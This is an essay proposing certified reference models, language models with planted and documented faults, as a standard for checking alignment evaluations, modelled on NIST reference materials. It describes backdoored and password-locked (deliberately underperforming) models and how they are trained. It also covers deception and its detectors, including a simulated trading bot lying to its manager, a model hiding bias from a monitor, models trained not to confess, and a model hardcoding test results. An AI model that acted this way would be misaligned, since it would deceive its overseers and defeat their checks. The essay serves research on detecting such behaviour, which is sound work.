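# Reference models with certified behaviours as a standard for alignment evaluations

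## Certified reference materials and the missing standard in alignment testing

A certified reference material is a sample with at least one property that a laboratory has measured by a valid procedure and documented on a certificate. Chemists and clinical laboratories analyse such samples to check whether their instruments and methods give correct results. Developers and outside researchers run alignment evaluations to find out whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model behaves as its makers intend. These evaluations are measurements too, but there is no agreed sample to check them against. One candidate is a reference model, a fixed language model (a system that generates text, like the one behind ChatGPT) with a documented behaviour. Its makers would plant the behaviour, such as writing insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the request, and state on a certificate how often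 it occurs. Evaluators who tested that model would then know beforehand what their test should find.

The case for reference models with certified behaviours relies on an analogy with chemistry, so the idea's prospects depend on exactly how chemists use reference materials and which of those steps can be carried out with a language model.

### Lead in blood, from certificate to result

Clinical laboratories measure lead in blood to detect exposure. For about three decades NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has produced blood samples that they can use to check their accuracy. One of these, *Toxic Metals and Metabolites in Frozen Human Blood*, comes as six small vials, two at each of three concentrations. Its certificate gives certified lead values of 1.480 ± 0.026, 4.947 ± 0.085 and 42.13 ± 0.63 micrograms per decilitre. The figure after each plus-or-minus sign is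 the uncertainty, and NIST is 95% confident that the true value lies within that interval. For further calculations, users treat the certified value as a normally distributed quantity with a standard deviation of half the stated uncertainty, about 0.043 at the middle concentration.

NIST and its partners pooled human blood from a commercial vendor, spiked the pools with standard solutions of each metal to reach the target concentrations, stirred them for 24 hours and filled the vials. Four laboratories then measured the lead, with NIST using a different variant of mass spectrometry from the other three. One of the four also compared vials to make sure that a buyer's vial would match the rest. The certificate expires on 1 February 2030 and is void if the blood is contaminated or modified. It covers only blood that the user has kept below −60 °C in an unopened vial, used within four hours of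 thawing and sampled in portions of at least 0.1 millilitres.

The same certificate also lists values of lower status. NIST gives the density of the blood as a "reference value", a best estimate whose uncertainty may leave out some sources of error. For thyroglobulin, a protein, NIST gives only an "information value" from a single laboratory, with no uncertainty, and does not allow anyone to use it to claim traceability.

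*Metrological Traceability*, NIST's guide by Possolo, Bruce and Watters, adopts the international definition of traceability as the property of a measurement result that allows one to relate the result to a reference through a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations, each of which adds to the uncertainty. The values for lead in the NIST blood are traceable in this way to the International System of Units (SI), through standards of mass and volume. The guide defines a reference material as one that is sufficiently uniform and stable in some specified property and has been shown to suit its purpose in a measurement. A *certified* reference material also comes with a certificate that gives the value, its uncertainty and a statement of traceability. Only results are traceable, so a laboratory cannot claim traceability for itself, and owning an instrument that NIST once calibrated is not enough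 to make its readings traceable.

Calibration connects one link to the next in two steps. The laboratory first measures standards of known concentration *x* and records the instrument's reading *y* for each, which yields a curve *y* = *f*(*x*). It then takes the reading for a patient's sample and works backwards along the curve to a concentration. NIST intends the frozen blood for a different operation, checking an instrument that is already calibrated. Suppose a laboratory has drawn its curve with lead solutions, measures the middle-level blood and obtains 5.30 micrograms per decilitre, with a standard deviation of 0.10 for its own procedure. The result is 0.353 above the certified value. The standard deviation of that difference is √(0.10² + 0.0425²), or about 0.109, so the gap is more than three standard deviations. The laboratory has a bias to track down, perhaps because something in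 blood that is absent from plain solutions disturbs the signal. If it had used the same blood to draw the curve, it could not have discovered the bias, because it would have fitted the curve to the sample meant to test it.

A laboratory that passes the check can then assign values to control samples it makes itself, another use NIST intends for the material. This adds a link to the traceability chain and some more uncertainty. Possolo and colleagues point out that agreement with a certified value meets only one of the requirements for traceability, and that a perfectly traceable result can still be too uncertain to be useful.

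Most of this apparatus traces measurements to SI units, and misbehaviour has no SI unit. The guide includes a closer case, in which a technician counts 63 neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, among 100 cells under a microscope. The count depends on a standard for what qualifies as a neutrophil, such as a varied collection of images with descriptions of the identifying features, which the SI does not provide. Possolo and colleagues would have the technician report 63 ± 8 to allow for variation between blood smears. They accept that such results can be traceable to a reference that the relevant community recognises. Measuring how often a model lies or sabotages its task also means counting instances, so the lack of a physical unit is no obstacle in principle, but it is harder to get a community to agree on what to count.

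### What an alignment evaluation tries to establish

"Alignment" has several incompatible definitions. In *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities that drew on more than 100 participants in an AI safety conference, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) observe that scientists still largely lack an understanding of what goals, if any, today's systems have. In practice, researchers therefore focus on behaviour and call a system aligned if it behaves as intended. Song, Xue and colleagues also distinguish a model's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (what it tends to do). Alignment evaluations mostly concern propensities. Developers usually hope to show that a model does *not* do something, such as deceive its users or undermine supervision, even in situations that no tester has tried.

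A language model is a network of simple computing units with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, that are set during training. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a much smaller and more specific set of examples, and is the most common way to give a finished model a new behaviour. An activation is the number a unit produces while the model processes a particular input, so activations change with every word even though the weights stay the same from one conversation to the next.

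A detector here is any method for judging whether a model or one of its responses is misaligned. Behavioural tests put the model in prepared situations, and a person or another model grades the responses. Because these tests use only the model's inputs and outputs, they are called black-box methods. Probes are white-box methods, which also use the model's internal activations. To build a probe, researchers collect activations from responses with known labels, such as honest and deceptive, and fit a small classifier that computes a score *w*·*a* + *b* from the list of activations *a*, with *w* and *b* chosen so that deceptive responses score high. An auditing agent is an AI system that investigates another model, choosing its own questions and following up suspicious answers. It can be black-box or white-box, depending on the tools its operators give it.

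Developers already combine alignment evaluation methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's internal monitoring system, which includes layers of activation probes, a reviewing model and an investigative agent.

Two numbers describe how good a detector is. Sensitivity is the share of bad models that it flags, and specificity is the share of benign models that it passes. A clean result means little without them. Let π be the probability, before any test, that a model is misaligned, *s* the detector's sensitivity and *c* its specificity. After a clean result, the probability that the model is misaligned all the same is

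π(1 − *s*) / [π(1 − *s*) + (1 − π)*c*].

If π = 10% and *c* = 95%, figures chosen only for illustration, a clean result from a detector with 90% sensitivity lowers the probability that the model is bad to about 1.2%. With a sensitivity of 20%, the probability falls only to 8.6%. At 5% it stays at 10%, because a detector that flags bad models no more often than good ones provides no information. The evaluator sees no alarm in all three cases, so the model may be sound or the detector may have missed the problem. More clean results from the same detector do little to separate these explanations if it misses the same problem each time.

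Song and colleagues give an example of such a blind spot. One AI system consistently gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code, and researchers discovered this only after its release. The *Singapore Consensus* concludes more generally that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

### Doubts about the instruments

The ambiguity matters most when a company bases a safety claim on clean results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment in the company's models is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this with four arguments, which draw on its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, an examination of how it trained the models in question, and the results of its alignment assessment. The assessment uses detectors. Anthropic lists,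 as one of the limitations, the possibility that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is more common than the company believes.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

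That last doubt is about the instrument, and reference materials exist to settle such doubts. The review could not settle it. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, although it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The review offers an informed judgement about the methods, but quantifying their sensitivity would require a set of models for which the right answer is already known.

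The complaint predates the METR review. In a passage on metrology, the science of measurement, Song and colleagues write that researchers have only recently begun to study AI risk assessment in these terms, and that current approaches generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. They find that existing benchmarks and audits are often weak in three kinds of validity. Internal validity means that a test measures the model's real abilities and not an artefact of test-taking. Construct validity means that a test accurately captures abstract notions such as deception or power-seeking. External validity is how far test results generalise to real use.

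A reference model would help most with internal validity, because an evaluator can check whether a test responds to a behaviour that is known to be present. It helps with construct validity only if the certified behaviour is a fair example of the abstract concept, and reciting a false sentence on cue may be a poor example of deception. It does not guarantee external validity, since a detector can do well on planted faults and badly on faults that arose in ordinary training. Song and colleagues call for technical methods of quantitative risk assessment, which they hope will reduce uncertainty and make comparisons between systems more reliable, but they do not propose certified samples in this passage.

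Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026, describes a six-week project in which staff from the nonprofit laboratory will work at OpenAI and assess how well the company's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what the task was for). They will have access to several models, their raw reasoning, many transcripts and some of the company's safety documentation, and they may use some tools of their own. Most evaluations get less outside review than this. However, the announced materials do not include models with a documented fault, so the reviewers will have to judge for themselves what a good evaluation would have found.

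Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of verifying and auditing is premature because no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. When companies report good scores on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. Cotra wants shared technical standards eventually, but she thinks the more urgent need is for far more concrete evidence, published in enough detail that outside scientists can judge it for themselves. For reference models, this means that a certificate issued too early could lend false precision to a test that works only on the certified model. But a public model with a known fault is also an easy way to produce the sort of evidence she asks for, since any group can try its detector on the model without trusting a company's account of its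 own tests.

### Model organisms as candidate references

Such a scheme could use model organisms, which safety researchers already build for other reasons. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a concerning or unusual behaviour so that they can study the behaviour or test methods for finding it. The behaviour may be a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, or a hidden objective that the model pursues without disclosing it.

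The term "model organism" comes from biology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), it spread in the 1990s with the large genome-sequencing projects, and biologists apply it to species such as the mouse, the fruit fly and the zebrafish. Standardisation started well before then. The Wistar Institute standardised its laboratory rats in 1906, and their low variability made results easier to reproduce. Philosophers disagree about how studying mice can teach us about humans. Some hold that the mouse represents features of other species, and others that it is a specimen from which scientists extrapolate based on shared ancestry or shared mechanisms. On either account, an inference from mice to humans needs some support beyond the mouse.

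Biologists have also used animals for something closer to measurement. Rabbits, and later *Xenopus* frogs, served as pregnancy tests because they reacted to human hormones. The frog was useful because its response was dependable, even though it was not a model of human reproduction. Model organisms in AI can similarly be used for study or for measurement. A researcher who wants to learn how deception develops in training needs a model in which it developed realistically, but does not need to know exactly how often the model deceives. For checking a detector, that rate matters a great deal, as does assurance that the model has not changed since it was measured. A model built for study may therefore make a poor reference until someone does the additional measuring.

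A reference model may still be useful before it is certified. *Metrological Tools for the Reference Materials and Reference Instruments* (Beauchamp, Camara and colleagues, 2020) arranges NIST's materials in a hierarchy. Results linked to materials near the bottom, some of them exploratory, are good enough for comparing methods and for checking whether a method gives the same answer twice. Calibrating and validating a method requires a better-established standard. Two teams that run their detectors on the same uncertified model can at least learn whether their results agree.

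Parts of a reference scheme for alignment already exist, but they have not been combined. Safety researchers make models with planted behaviours. Anthropic draws on adversarially designed training in its risk report. OpenAI tests its monitoring on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, which are a kind of known sample, though the company produces them itself. Metrologists have the definitions and decades of practice in writing certificates. Combining these would produce a model with a stated behaviour and a stated uncertainty, in a form that laboratories other than the maker's could obtain and use.

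An earlier NIST material, *Toxic Metals in Caprine Blood*, also suggests where the joining may be difficult. Its lead was endogenous, meaning it was already in the goats' blood, while NIST added other metals afterwards. Planted behaviours resemble the added metals, whereas the misalignment that worries developers would be endogenous, an unintended product of ordinary training. A detector may respond differently to the two.

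A chain from a certified model to a judgement about a real one would have five links, in this order:

1. Stating the property. The makers describe a behaviour, and the conditions under which it appears, precisely enough that two laboratories would count the same responses.
2. Making the model. They train the behaviour into a model and try to avoid side effects that would give it away or disturb the rest of its conduct.
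3. Measuring it. Laboratories establish how often the behaviour appears when the trigger is present (the expression rate) and how often it appears without one (leakage), and put both on a certificate with their uncertainties.
4. Calibrating a detector. Evaluators run the detector on models with and without the behaviour, set its threshold, and estimate its sensitivity and specificity on further models that they did not use to set it.
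5. Carrying the result over. Evaluators apply the detector to a model whose condition nobody knows, and rely on error rates from planted faults to interpret what it finds. This step requires commutability, chemists' term for a reference material on which measuring methods relate to one another as they do on real samples.

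## Which behaviours a certificate could state

A certificate must first state a model's behaviour as definitely as NIST's states the amount of lead in blood. This is easy for some planted behaviours. For others, whether a response counts depends on why the model gave it, which is much harder to observe. Four candidates, from easiest to hardest to state, are a response to a trigger, underperformance that a password lifts, a hidden objective, and strategic deception.

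### What would settle each case

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) mentions a model that researchers fine-tuned to give wrong answers if the user's name is Alice. To test for this property, a tester sends a model the same questions from Alice and from users with other names, and marks the answers against a key. If the model gives wrong answers to Alice but not to the others, it has the property, whatever goes on inside the network. The tester has to know the trigger, but whoever planted the behaviour can supply it. A certificate for a benign model is harder to write, because no finite test can rule out a trigger nobody has thought of. It could state only that the listed behaviours did not appear under the listed conditions.

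A password-locked model does badly at some task unless the prompt contains a password. The tester asks the same questions with and without the password. If the model scores high with it and low without it, the model has the ability but does not use it when the password is missing. When an ordinary model scores low, the tester cannot tell whether it lacks the ability or is not using it. The property is still a difference between two counts.

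Certifying a hidden objective requires more varied evidence. Suppose the makers have trained a model to steer customers towards one supplier without admitting it. Testers could give the model kinds of purchasing decisions that were absent from its training, vary which supplier offers the better deal, and ask what influenced its advice. If the model consistently favoured one supplier, even when this cost the customer money, and consistently denied doing so, that would be strong evidence. It would not prove that the model has a single objective, because a set of separate habits could produce the same answers on every test so far and different answers on the next. The makers could still certify the rates of biased advice and denial over a described range of tasks, and use the word "objective" only in the accompanying notes.

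Strategic deception is a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires evidence that the system pursues an objective, that it represents misleading the recipient as a way to advance that objective, and that it chose its output for that reason. In the paper's example, a model tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement as a treatment for anxiety. The model may lack accurate information and produce something plausible. It may have learned in training that people reward agreement. Or it may pursue the objective of keeping the user engaged and have chosen the claim because it serves that objective. The output is identical in all three cases, so the paper distinguishes them by the best-supported explanation of the output. A certificate stating that a model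 strategically deceives would therefore certify an explanation of the model's outputs.

### Why labelled examples are scarce

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind doubt that researchers can currently support such explanations well enough. They argue that evaluating a deception detector requires examples that someone can confidently label as deceptive or honest. For strategic deception, the label is a claim about what the model believes and is trying to achieve, and the usual ways of producing examples leave other explanations open. Researchers therefore lack the examples they need to show that a detector works on the behaviour it is meant to catch. Smith and colleagues consider this the main bottleneck in research on AI deception, though not an insurmountable one.

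The premise about beliefs and aims needs some defence, because a language model may have neither. Smith and colleagues take the pragmatic view that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict the system's behaviour. On this view, an observer who knows two of a system's beliefs, desires and actions can often infer the third. Observers can work out what an animal believes because they can guess its desires (food, safety, mates) and watch its actions. With a language model, they are unsure of the desires, and the beliefs shift with the wording of the prompt. In a plain conversation, the model's only actions are further statements, so if it contradicts itself, no other action shows which statement reflects its real belief.

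The argument applies only to detectors that should recognise deceptive intent, ideally without behavioural evidence. Flattery and other misleading habits can also do harm, but Smith and colleagues point out that developers can measure these in a model's outputs and correct them with ordinary training. A model that deceives strategically might undermine the measurement. The argument therefore affects certificates for deceptive intent, the property for which a reliable reference would be most valuable, but not certificates for a trigger response.

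### Reflex, role-play and changed beliefs

One alternative explanation is reflex. Smith and colleagues adapt a scale of deception that Mitchell and Thompson introduced for animals in 1986. The lowest level is passive deception, such as the camouflage of a stick insect, which cannot stop looking like a twig. Conditioned deception responds to the surroundings, but instinct or learned habit is enough to explain it. An opossum plays dead when threatened, and a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet may just have learned that whining gets it into the garden. Only the top level, complex or tactical deception, is strategic in the relevant sense, because the deceiver acts for the effect on another mind, as a poker player does when bluffing.

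The dog's owner could look sceptical and see whether the whining changes. If it doesn't, the dog is probably following a habit. The equivalent test for a model is to change what the recipient believes, or how they would react, and see whether the false statements change too. The model that misleads Alice would probably keep making the same false statements, since nothing suggests that they are aimed at making her believe anything in particular.

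A harder case is a model trained by reinforcement learning to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring some nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured groups in more critical language, which the monitor did not detect. It may have planned to conceal its reasons, or it may have learned a reflex to write harshly about certain people. Smith and colleagues expect that it was a reflex, because the training was so narrow, but think only further investigation could settle the question.

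Role-play is another alternative. Researchers who found it hard to make a well-behaved assistant lie have often put it in a fictional scene. One prompt in Ren and colleagues' honesty benchmark, MASK, casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. After a breach, the president asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that it was, but it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. This answer is dishonest under MASK's rules, but the model may have been playing a part without deceiving anyone, like an actor whose audience knows it is watching a play.

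Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to meet the MASK prompts in real use. The larger and newer models mostly rated them as unconvincing, and much less plausible than a control set of prompts from real applications. When asked who would write such a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often named a safety researcher or a machine-learning engineer for the MASK prompts, but seldom for the control set. Telling the model that it could stop role-playing almost always brought back its normal identity. These results are suggestive at best, because asking whether a prompt is realistic may itself lead a model to doubt it. MASK is also meant mainly for comparing how readily different models lie, which does not require each label to be as reliable.

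In the remaining alternative, the prompt changes what the model believes, so that a false statement is sincere. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) saying it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept calling itself Qwen when questioned, and gave up the claim only when the researchers presented convincing evidence against it or used contrived prompts resembling jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around a model's training. Simple obedience to the system prompt does not seem to explain this, since an instruction to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, and neither did obviously fictional identities. The models also rated the Qwen prompts as far more plausible than the MASK ones. Smith and colleagues infer that a believable prompt can change what a model believes about itself.

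That inference is weaker than the observation behind it, because a committed liar would also stick to its story under questioning. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that interrogation is unreliable when a model may be keeping up a lie. The main reason to think Gemini's belief changed is that the prompt gave it no evident reason to lie. This uncertainty is enough to undermine a certificate. If the makers of a reference model used this set-up and labelled every "I am Qwen" as a lie, a detector that correctly recognised sincere answers would appear to be missing lies.

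Evaluators can tolerate some random errors in labels, but the errors here would not be random. If role-play explains one MASK answer, it probably explains most of them, and an evaluator would then be calibrating a detector of role-play rather than deception. Researchers also disagree about whole classes of example. Shi and colleagues list a simulated insider-trading case and sleeper-agent models that misbehave on a trigger among the documented instances of strategic deception. Smith and colleagues think the trading case may be role-play and the sleeper agents' behaviour may be conditioned, so two laboratories that each followed one of these papers would count different cases as deception.

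### Five ways round the problem

A certificate could avoid judging intent by stating how often a model says something it knows to be false. Such statements are easier to elicit than strategic lies, and a detector for them would be useful because strategic deceivers often need to make them. But testers would still have to establish what the model believes. A model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger may know the right answer, or its training may have taught it that the trigger changes which answer is right. Testers also need a rule for which statements to check. In one MASK scenario, a church's assistant admitted that staff knew about a rodent infestation, but invented reassuring details about where the animals were and about a pest-control firm. MASK labelled the answer honest because it checks a single proposition, in this case whether the staff knew, while an automated judge that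 read the whole conversation labelled it deceptive. A model can also mislead without saying anything false. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 deception benchmarks, of which all test fabrication, nine test omission, and only three touch on statements that are true but misleading.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this could supply the labels. When a model has written that it intends to deceive, the label is usually hard to dispute, and Smith and colleagues accept such labels as sound for the models of 2025. The most sophisticated examples of deception they knew of all relied on written reasoning. They object, however, that this method labels every model that deceives without writing about it as benign. A detector that only picks up talk of deceiving would score perfectly, and its score would not show how well it detects unwritten deception. Later models may deceive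 without writing about it because they can compute more before writing anything, encode their reasoning, or no longer reason in words. Certifying a reference model on its written reasoning would be legitimate, provided the certificate covered only deception that the model spells out.

Smith and colleagues had hoped to get further by fine-tuning, which makers of reference models would also use. Training a model to lie more often changes its actions directly and may not change its beliefs, so it probably produces a reflex. Smith and colleagues put the password-locked and backdoored models made by a team at the UK AI Security Institute in this category. A subtler method is to train a model on invented documents that treat a false claim as true, so that the model might come to believe it. The makers would then know one of the model's beliefs and could recognise a statement that contradicts it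 as a lie. They would still have to verify that the model holds the belief, because Slocum and colleagues, whom Smith and colleagues cite, found that this training works only sometimes, and less well for implausible claims. Makers can also train a model not to admit a belief as soon as it is asked, but then they can no longer check the belief by asking. The best option may be a belief that also affects the model's other behaviour. Researchers have trained models to believe that the user is of a particular gender and not to reveal this directly, and the belief still affects how the models behave.

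Cases from ordinary use are less artificial. An agent that edits files or runs programs can be caught doing one thing and reporting another, which is better evidence of deception than two conflicting sentences. Real tasks are also more complicated, which leaves more room for innocent explanations, and Smith and colleagues think that current models may not deceive strategically in such settings at all. They still see practical value in specifying an observable fault, such as altering a test so that faulty code passes, because it gives researchers a demanding target for detectors without having to settle what the model intended. This comes close to giving up on certifying strategic deception, which may be the right choice for a certificate.

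Detectors trained on simple deception might still work on complex deception. Smith and colleagues object that nobody can check this, though they do not predict that the detectors will fail. A developer, they argue, would want evidence that a detector works before pausing a deployment because of its alarm. They propose one test that needs no labels. Two equally skilled players compete in a game that rewards lying, and one of them gets the lie detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the time, the detector is providing useful information. The test's designers would have to make sure that the detector was not just recognising who had been dealt the liar's role. Even a clean result would show only that the detector helps in the game, and would not provide the sensitivity and specificity that a reference model is supposed to provide.

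### Two devices from metrology

In *Approaches for the production of reference materials with qualitative properties* (2024), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) explains how to handle a group of properties that do not suit ordinary measurement. Some are nominal, meaning that two values can only be the same or different. A maple tree's species, for example, is a nominal property with more than 160 possible values. Others are ordinal, meaning that users can rank the values but cannot subtract or divide them. Stage IV cancer is worse than stage II, but not twice as bad. ISO acknowledges that the standard definitions of measurement uncertainty and metrological traceability do not fit such values. Producers can instead express their confidence in a value, for instance as a probability, and document an unbroken chain of qualitative comparisons. Any numerical measurements that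 support the value still need the usual uncertainty and traceability.

This suits part of a model certificate. The kind of planted behaviour is a nominal property, and the levels of deception form an ordinal scale. ISO also allows producers to assign a value based on provenance, the documented origin of the material, and makers of a reference model have its training records. For a trigger response, those records combined with a behavioural test would justify high confidence. For strategic deception, the records show what the makers intended the model to learn, which may not be what it learned. Nobody has an agreed example of a strategically deceptive model to compare it with, in the way botanists can compare a doubtful maple with specimens whose species they agree on. A producer could therefore write "strategic deception, confidence 70%" in the proper form without good grounds for the 70%.

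The other device is the World Health Organization (WHO) International Unit (IU), which is defined by a physical sample. *Applying the science of measurement to biology* (Coxon, Longstaff and Burns, 2019) traces the practice to the 1890s. Emil von Behring had found that serum from horses inoculated with diphtheria bacteria could treat the disease, but batches varied greatly in strength. Paul Ehrlich solved the problem by expressing each batch's potency relative to one standard serum. Biologists still do this for substances too complex to describe fully in chemical terms.

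Most of today's WHO standards come from the UK's National Institute for Biological Standards and Control (NIBSC). NIBSC explains that the contents of the ampoule define the International Unit (IU), which does not exist apart from the standard, and that the standard also helps to define *what* is being measured. The number assigned to the first standard is typically arbitrary and carries no uncertainty. When stocks run low, laboratories calibrate a replacement against the existing standard. ISO's *Reference materials* (2016), a technical report that ISO withdrew in February 2026, states that both the traceability chain and the uncertainty calculation start from the WHO standard. It adds that this approach is mandatory in some situations, particularly for qualitative properties.

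Measuring against a shared standard can greatly reduce disagreement between laboratories. In *WHO International Standards for antibodies* (Kemp, Panicker and colleagues, 2024), laboratories measured antibodies to several types of human papillomavirus. For one type, eight laboratories tested the same pooled serum from vaccinated people, and the highest result was about 36 times the lowest. When each laboratory divided its result by its own reading of the candidate standard, the ratio fell to about 6. A common reference model might do the same for a trigger behaviour that laboratories grade with different strictness. If one laboratory's grader flags half as many responses as another's on every model, dividing each laboratory's scores by its own score on the reference model cancels the difference.

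Declaring that one carefully made model contains one unit of scheming would let laboratories agree on a number without agreeing on a definition, but the unit would have neither an agreed natural case behind it nor an independent effect to confirm that the model contained the right thing. Ehrlich's standard had such an effect, since the serum treated diphtheria in patients. Kemp and colleagues made their candidate standards from the blood of naturally infected women, so they knew where the antibodies had come from. Without either check, laboratories might reproduce one another's scores perfectly while measuring something other than scheming, such as a tendency to write melodramatically. The unit could at most serve as a stopgap, as IU values did for vitamins and antibiotics. Coxon and colleagues note that weights replaced those values once chemists had fully characterised the substances.

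### Two property lines

The difference shows most clearly in the wording of the certificates themselves. With invented figures, the property line for a password-locked model could read:

> With no system prompt, and with the most probable option taken as its answer, the model correctly answers 70% ± 4% of four-option questions drawn from pool Q if the prompt begins with the password, and 30% ± 4% if it does not. These rates were measured on 500 questions, and the margins are for 95% confidence.

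A second laboratory with the model, the password and the question pool can repeat the measurement by scoring each answer against the answer key. If it gets a different number, the two laboratories can look for the cause, but they have no reason to disagree about what the number means. The line in the certificate contains no claim that the model is hiding its ability or knows the answers it fails to give, and a detector of underperformance can be checked without such a claim.

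For a "scheming" model, the corresponding line might be:

> Share of responses in which the model strategically deceives its overseers: 12% ± 3%.

Suppose the figure comes from the insider-trading simulation that several deception studies have used. The model plays a trading bot, receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use, trades on it anyway, and then has to report to its manager. In 500 runs, it denies 60 times that it had the tip. One laboratory counts all 60 and reports 12%. Another believes the model was playing a role for a user it did not expect to fool, and counts none. A third counts only the 25 runs in which the written reasoning contains a plan to mislead the manager, and reports 5%. The stated uncertainty covers only chance variation between runs. Ten times as many runs would shrink it to about ±0.9%, but the three results would stay as far apart because each laboratory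 is estimating a different quantity.

The makers could repair the line by describing what they observed:

> In trading task T, the model trades on the tip and then denies having had it in 12% ± 3% of runs if company policy forbids such trades, and in 2% ± 1% of runs if policy allows them.

This version can be certified. The contrast between the two conditions is also evidence about motive, of the kind that Shi and colleagues call incentive-sensitive evaluation, although a conditioned response to the policy's wording could produce it too. The line no longer includes the word "scheming", and the makers should not put it back in the title. Participants in a 2012 ISO meeting on traceability warned of this kind of gap between the quantity a producer claims and the one it measured. The new wording also narrows the use of the model. ISO cautions that writing the whole procedure into the definition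 of a property limits where the material applies and how commutable it is. A detector that did well against this certificate would have shown only that it can recognise false denials in one trading task.

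## How models with known behaviours are made

What a maker can certify about a model depends on how they made it. Almost every candidate so far is an ordinary language model that researchers fine-tuned on examples of a fault. They chose the examples, but the training algorithm set the weights, and nobody can tell from the weights exactly what the model learned. A few researchers write the weights themselves, so they know how the model works before running it. So far they can do this only for tasks that a program can carry out.

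### Backdoors and passwords

To plant a backdoor, a maker needs two sets of examples. In the first, the prompts contain the trigger and the responses show the planted behaviour. In the second, the prompts are similar but lack the trigger, and the responses are normal. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model's weights to make each response more probable after its prompt. Without the normal examples, the model may learn to show the planted behaviour even when the trigger is absent.

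Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, followed this recipe to make three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with eight billion weights, each with a different medical bias. One leans towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, another chooses aggressive treatment for young patients, and the third gives low doses to Asian patients. For each bias they generated 1,500 exam-style questions with the trigger and 500 without it. They trained the model only on which option to pick, so any reasoning it writes out comes from the original Llama. They compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates the chosen answer, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. They recommend DPO, which did less damage to the model's medical knowledge.

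A maker can also plant a backdoor during a model's initial training. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, made small language models that write gibberish after a certain keyword. They mixed the poisoned text in throughout training for one model and added it at the end for another. Adding it late helps with reference work because the clean and poisoned models then differ only by small changes and form a matched pair. Models trained separately from the start differ in many ways unrelated to the backdoor.

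Password-locking is the reverse of a backdoor, because the model shows the fault unless the prompt contains a password. The maker collects a good and a poor answer to each question, perhaps taking the poor ones from a weaker model, and fine-tunes the model to give the good answer with the password and the poor one without it. The maker can then compare the locked model's score when given the password with its score before locking. If the two scores match, the training has suppressed the ability without destroying it.

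With either method, the maker knows the trigger, the intended response and every training example. Only testing can show whether variations on the trigger, such as a misspelt password or a patient whose sex is implied but not stated, also set off the behaviour.

Nor does any formula convert a number of examples into an expression rate. Makers adjust the strength by trial. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted the same harmless quirks by seven methods and tuned the learning rate and the amount of data until the rates roughly matched. Almost all versions of a quirk ended up within six percentage points of a common target. Wang and colleagues used a simpler control, averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones:

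*W* = (1 − *q*)*W*<sub>original</sub> + *q* *W*<sub>fine-tuned</sub>.

The model has the full behaviour at *q* = 1 and none of it at *q* = 0, but the behaviour does not weaken steadily in between. In one model with the age bias, the rate of biased answers stayed at roughly three in four when *q* was lowered to 0.8. At 0.6 the rate was below the minimum that Wang and colleagues had set.

### The AuditBench models

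Training a broad disposition into a model takes more elaborate data than training a backdoor, which needs only a narrow link between a cue and a response. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) documented the process in unusual detail in *AuditBench*. They started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model with 70 billion weights, and chose 14 behaviours. Some, like flattery and self-promotion, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in particular settings. One model favours Russia's geopolitical interests when discussing policy, one has only praise for the work of Anthropic researchers, and one responds to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. Sheshadri and colleagues used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the models not to confess to it, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

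Whenever Sheshadri and colleagues test any of these models, they give it a system prompt saying that it is PRISM-4, a fictitious assistant from a fictitious company. The prompt does not mention the behaviour. A certificate for one of these models would have to specify that prompt as a condition of use, much as NIST specifies how to store and thaw its blood reference materials.

The training leaves Llama's weights unchanged and adds an adapter. Where a layer used a weight matrix *W*, it now uses *W* + *BA*, and training changes only the two thin matrices *B* and *A*. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the adapter a rank of 64, so *B* has 64 columns and *A* has 64 rows. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, the adapter has about one million trainable numbers, compared with 67 million in the full matrix. Removing the adapter restores the original Llama for comparison.

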